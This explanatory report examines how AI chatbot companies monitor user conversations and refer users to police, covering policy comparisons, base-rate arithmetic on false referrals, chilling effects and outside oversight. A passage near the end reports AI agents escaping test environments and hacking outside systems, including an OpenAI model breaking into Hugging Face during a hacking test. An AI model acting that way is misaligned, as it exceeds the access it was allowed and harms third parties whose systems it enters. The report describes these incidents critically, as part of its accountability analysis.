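Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decision. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking people about a city's precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who judged the risk beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify a further precaution. Most of those who knew a flood had happened thought the city should have taken it. Someone who reads the Tumbler Ridge conversations now will also struggle to imagine how they looked in June 2025, among many others that mentioned guns.

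Hindsight bias does not excuse every lapse in monitoring, because investigators can check whether Uber reviewed its recordings, or whether anyone at Google opened the 38 flags, without guessing how likely a death seemed at the time.

Successful interventions are harder to find. In Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), threat assessment specialists described dangerous cases involving chatbots and said that interventions had stopped them before any violence. These cases are evidence that early action can help, but the specialists cannot know how many of the people involved would have attacked someone. They also see few of the people nobody reported.

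OpenAI's reassessment of old flags could show how many more people it would report under its new criteria. To learn whether those criteria identify dangerous users, an independent body would have to follow a random sample of flagged users, including those whose cases reviewers had closed, and count how many later committed violence. The sample would have to be very large because attacks are rare, and the body would have to match users with police records without identifying them to the police.

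## What AI companies disclose about their monitoring and who can check it

Anyone who wanted to follow up flagged users in this way would have to start with what the companies publish, which is mostly privacy policies, terms of service and safety notices, along with a few counts of bans and government requests. These documents give some idea of when a company may report a user to the police, but almost no idea of how often its reports are justified.

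### A standard for reporting users

In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues collected 27 of these documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They judged the documents against a standard for when a referral is justified, starting from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that each setting has its own norms for sharing information. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss symptoms with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. If the recipient, the kind of information or the conditions for sharing it change, somebody has to justify the change.

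Because chatbot conversations have no settled norms yet, Cheon and colleagues assume that a company should use a conversation only to produce replies, unless it can justify another use. They describe this as a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect.

One paper compares three sets of US rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm, to decide what could justify a referral: HIPAA's health privacy rules, the Stored Communications Act's emergency exceptions for email and messaging providers, and California's rules for psychotherapists. It labels most of the conditions that all three share "required". "Presumptive" conditions allow narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance. "Recommended" conditions give users more protection, but a referral can be justified without them.

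| Criterion | What it demands | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | Harm that is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | A person, place or group that is apparently at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgement | A decision based on facts in the conversation, human review, and published deciding factors | Required |
| Recipient | Police only for risks to others, not for self-harm | Recommended |
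| Minimal information | Only what is necessary, with the types published | Required |
| Later use | Separate control before the state punishes a user for the conversation itself | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Published criteria and procedures; telling the user once the danger has passed | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards |

All three sets of rules mention imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues normally require it while allowing exceptions, because an attacker may buy a gun before choosing a date. They would allow a referral in that case if a person confirmed from the conversation that the user intended an attack and could realistically carry it out. A user who wrote "I want to kill them" in anger, with no sign of a plan, should not be referred.

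Cheon and colleagues propose that companies use human review and publish the factors used in decisions. The three sets of rules include neither measure, so a company that does neither falls short of a proposed standard but isn't necessarily breaking any law.

### What the six companies' policies allow

Three of the paper's authors independently judged six companies on eight points. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements, and the majority decided the other seven. Six of the 41 concerned whether companies tell users about a referral afterwards, which was easy to agree on because no company mentioned doing so. The raters agreed least about what information companies hand over, with unanimous judgements for only three of the six companies. All three followed the same guidelines, so their agreement does not show that the guidelines were right.

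| Company | When it may disclose a conversation unasked | Who decides | Limit on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff | None stated |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated | "Limited information" |
| Meta | Many situations, including emergencies, fraud and threats to its property | Not stated | None stated |
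| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or property; its terms also reserve "sole discretion" | Not stated | None stated |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | None stated |
| xAI | Protecting rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | None stated |

OpenAI has the most specific policy and was the only company to rule out sending self-harm cases to the police, which it did in a notice from August 2025. Google and xAI do not say that they might refer cases to the police. None of the six companies requires an identifiable target or publishes which facts would decide whether it refers a case.

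Five of the companies have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data. Google also promises to tell them about emergency requests once the emergency has passed. But none promises to tell users about referrals, so users may be more likely to find out when the police request a conversation than when a company gives the police one unasked.

OpenAI's safety notice of April 2026 limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy, updated in September, lets it share data with governments to protect its property or deal with violations of its terms. OpenAI does not explain which document takes precedence. Of the six companies, only OpenAI limits its referrals to threats of violence, and only if the notice takes precedence over the policy. Microsoft's limit on the information it hands over also does not apply if its general privacy statement takes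 precedence.

The raters first gave priority to the broad policies, then decided that the specific notices should prevail and judged seven of the 48 items again. Cheon and colleagues disclose this change and give both sets of results, but their most favourable finding about OpenAI depends on a rule they adopted after the first round. OpenAI could clarify which documents prevail by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

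Other findings depend on similar choices. Microsoft's promise to pass on only limited information may not apply to its chatbot, Copilot. Anthropic has a separate exception for imminent physical harm or death, and the raters read it as covering only government requests. If it also covers referrals, Anthropic's policy is somewhat more specific than the table shows.

A company may be more or less careful in practice than its policies suggest. Anthropic's documents do not mention that a person decides on referrals, yet an employee read the Florida user's conversation before the company called the police. OpenAI describes a sequence of automated flags, human review and deeper investigation, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

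Companies can publish more detail when they choose to. OpenAI says that a trained person reviews every alert to an adult user's trusted contact, that it tries to finish the review within an hour, and that the alert contains no chat transcript. No comparable detail is available about what the company sends to the police.

### What the companies count

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is the only such count from any company discussed here. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not break the figure down by country or type of threat, compare it with earlier quarters, or say how many referrals led to arrests. The company has not committed to including any of these numbers in its promised safety reports, the first of which is due in early 2027.

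OpenAI wrote that its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to news reports about two cases. In one, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The dates imply that he was arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter it was describing.

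A Florida case gives stronger evidence that a referral can help. OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The police then found that he had been sending her anonymous messages, according to TechSpot. Zhou had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, though his lawyer said he owned none. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Whether or not he would have killed anyone, the police found harmful behaviour outside the chat.

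The companies publish more about government requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter. OpenAI made nearly three times as many referrals in the third quarter. The company may now be sending more conversations to the police on its own initiative than the police ask for, although the periods differ and a request can cover several accounts.

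OpenAI also seems to apply a strict test to urgent police requests. It received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Outsiders can therefore see how often it refuses these requests, but not how many possible referrals its own staff reject.

Anthropic publishes more about bans. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans, and about 11% of those appeals succeeded. If every wrongly banned user appealed successfully, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. The first figure is probably too low, since some wrongly banned users will open an account elsewhere instead of appealing. The second may be far too high, because spammers and fraudsters have little reason to appeal.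 Anthropic decides the appeals itself. It gives no figure for police referrals.

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis concluded in June 2026 that the criteria, volumes and error rates of referrals were "almost entirely outside public view" (Christakis (2026), *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*). OpenAI has since published one figure for the volume of referrals, but no error rate.

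Some error rates are easy to measure. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the automated systems had classified them, and checked whether Ash had missed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If a random sample of n conversations contains no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations.

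This method would not work for rare attacks. Among a billion users, a limit of 0.5% would still allow five million missed attackers. To show that a company misses fewer than one attacker per ten million users, reviewers would need to check about 30 million users and find no missed attackers. An auditor could measure false alarms with much less work, by following up on a few hundred of the people the company had referred.

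### Why most referrals could be wrong

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A monitoring process catches 80% of the attackers and wrongly refers one in every 100,000 other users. It makes 80 correct referrals and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% are correct.

The share of correct referrals is

tN / (tN + f(U − N))

where U is the number of users, N the number of attackers, t the share of attackers caught and f the share of harmless users referred. For half the referrals to be correct, the process could make only 80 false ones, so f would have to fall to one in 12.5 million. That is 125 times better than one in 100,000. Catching every attacker would help much less, because 100 correct referrals among 10,100 is still only about 1%.

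*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) makes similar projections for software that detects mental health crises. An accurate filter can still produce mostly false alarms when real crises are rare.

Human review can greatly increase the share of referrals that are correct. Suppose the process only flags users, and reviewers then confirm 90% of the flagged attackers and dismiss 99% of the flagged harmless users. They would refer 72 attackers and about 100 harmless people, so about 42% of referrals would be correct. However, the company would miss 28 attackers instead of 20. To make half the referrals correct while still missing only 28 attackers, reviewers would have to dismiss about 99.3% of the flagged harmless users.

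Reviewers can only do this if they notice things the software missed, and a realistic murder story might fool both the reviewers and the software. Reviewers would also have to read roughly 126 flagged cases for each real attacker, and people's attention tends to drift when they seldom find anything.

OpenAI's actual process must wrongly refer a smaller share of users than the unreviewed process. At 200 referrals a quarter, it would make about 800 a year. If ChatGPT has a billion users, that is one user in 1.25 million, even if every referral is wrong. But if only 100 of those users are planning attacks, at most 12.5% of the referrals can be correct.

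The result also depends on which harms the company is looking for. Far more people plan to hurt a partner or relative than to attack a school. If 10,000 of the billion users were planning serious violence of any kind, the unreviewed process would make 8,000 correct referrals and 10,000 false ones, so about 44% would be correct. But 800 referrals a year could reach at most 8% of those dangerous users. OpenAI could avoid both making many false referrals and missing many dangerous users only if the number of dangerous users were close to the number it referred and its reviewers were extremely accurate.

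False referrals vary in how much damage they do. A false referral might lead to a single phone call from a police officer or bring help to someone in distress, but it can also lead to weeks in jail. To compare this damage with the harm that referrals prevent, outsiders would need to know what happened after each referral.

### Whether people hold back

Harmless users may also suffer if they become afraid to confide in a chatbot. The best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. Cheon and colleagues cite Penney (2016), who found that people read fewer privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about US surveillance, and Marthews and Tucker (2014), who found a fall in searches for terms that users thought might attract the government's attention. In a survey by Penney (2017), most respondents said they would search more carefully if they knew the government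 was monitoring online activity.

The studies of behaviour are more convincing than the survey, since people do not always do what they predict. But behaviour may have changed after the leaks for other reasons, such as a loss of interest in the topics. Government surveillance of searches also differs from a company's review of chatbot conversations. Some people might worry less about a company, while others might worry more because they reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine.

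Cheon and colleagues cite a study in which fear of coercive intervention led some patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. A chatbot user who expected a visit from the police might do the same, and so would not get a crisis hotline number or advice to see a doctor. This is a good reason not to refer self-harm cases to the police.

The effect on speech could grow even if companies do not change how they monitor, because other users may become more careful after hearing about arrests like that of the Florida woman who treated Claude as a diary.

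A provider could test this by showing a clear notice about referrals to a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users discussed sensitive subjects. But if users who saw the notice mentioned violence less, the provider would not know whether they had fewer violent thoughts or had just stopped typing them.

Tran and colleagues (2025) asked chatbot users what kinds of sharing they would accept. Users considered their conversations sensitive, and their willingness to share them depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A police referral normally meets neither condition, because the police need to know who the user is and the company does not ask permission. Users might still accept an exception for threats to someone's life, and a survey could ask them about this. Their answers would not settle whether to adopt the exception,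 because potential victims also have an interest in the rule.

### Outside checks on the companies

Under the voluntary White House accord on AI of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors could start work before they know which standards to apply. Microsoft, one of the six companies whose policies Cheon and colleagues studied, is not on the list.

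The companies hire the auditors, so the arrangement has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old audit system. The standards will also need to specify whether "internal controls" include decisions about users, because an auditor could thoroughly examine how a company protects its models from theft without looking at any referrals.

The European Commission has legal powers it can use without companies' consent. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and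 hacked other organisations' systems. The investigations would examine how the companies control their models, not how they treat users.

EU law also requires some reports on content moderation, but these cover only some features of the companies' chatbots. Anthropic reports on certain features of Claude.ai, and OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers ChatGPT's search feature.

Outside the EU, regulators have fewer powers. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in their sample of 20 jurisdictions were in binding law. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states have subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety. A subpoena can force a company to produce records it would not publish, but the public may not see them unless the states sue or publish their findings.

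Another proposal is to license the organisations that evaluate AI systems. A regulator could then withdraw the licence of an evaluator that hid problems to please its client. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require such a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

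Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they misreported pollution, so licensing evaluators would probably not be enough. The regulator would also need to control who chose and paid them, and have someone recheck their work.

An OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI published a report on the incident, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published another with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report contained almost none of the model's own reasoning, whereas METR's quoted it. Readers could therefore learn more from the outside investigators about why the model acted as it did.

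METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to do this work. Its technical contact at the company, Tomek Korbak, was one of three safety employees OpenAI later fired. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that fear and unclear rules inside the company weaken outside scrutiny. They have an interest in criticising their dismissal, and their letter cannot show how other employees reacted. Even so, outside investigators often depend on staff to tell them which records exist and what they mean.

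Employees can also warn executives about problems, but the executives may not listen. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their tests, two employees warned senior executives that security was inadequate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI has said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if an outside auditor could read them and report on how the company responded.

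### The five conditions for unaccountable power

Chatbot providers meet the five conditions for unaccountable power to different degrees.

Providers mostly meet the condition of exclusive sight. Users can reread their own conversations, but they cannot see whether a reviewer has opened them or what the reviewer concluded. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) needed leaked internal documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, which is separate from looking for threats. Someone charged with a crime may eventually see the evidence, but a user whom the police quietly investigated and cleared may never learn that the company reported them.

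US law generally permits emergency disclosures without requiring them, so the companies decide which conversations to report. OpenAI's written policies narrow this discretion if its safety notice takes precedence over its privacy policy. Anthropic reserves "sole discretion", which is about as broad as a policy can be. All six companies wrote their own criteria and can change them, so a strict policy protects users only as long as the company keeps it.

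Several bodies can question a provider, but none of those described here routinely examines its referrals. Courts usually become involved after an arrest or a death. The state investigators have demanded records about user safety, which might include referrals, but only for a single inquiry. The Commission is mainly concerned with models, and the auditors under the White House accord have yet to show what they will check. Banned users can appeal only to the company.

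A provider that misses a threat may face lawsuits, bad publicity and government pressure. It risks much less by reporting a harmless person, although OpenAI does face a proposed class action over reviewers reading private conversations. Companies also publish nothing that would show whether they report too many people.

Providers meet the **no exit** condition least, because people can switch to another chatbot or run a freely available model on their own computer. Switching may not gain them much privacy, since all six companies reserve broad rights to disclose conversations, and many people lack the equipment or skill to run a good model themselves. In May 2026, Meta added another option, a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its chatbot inside hardware that Meta cannot see into. Christakis welcomes this protection for users but notes that a company that cannot read a conversation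 also cannot step in to prevent harm.
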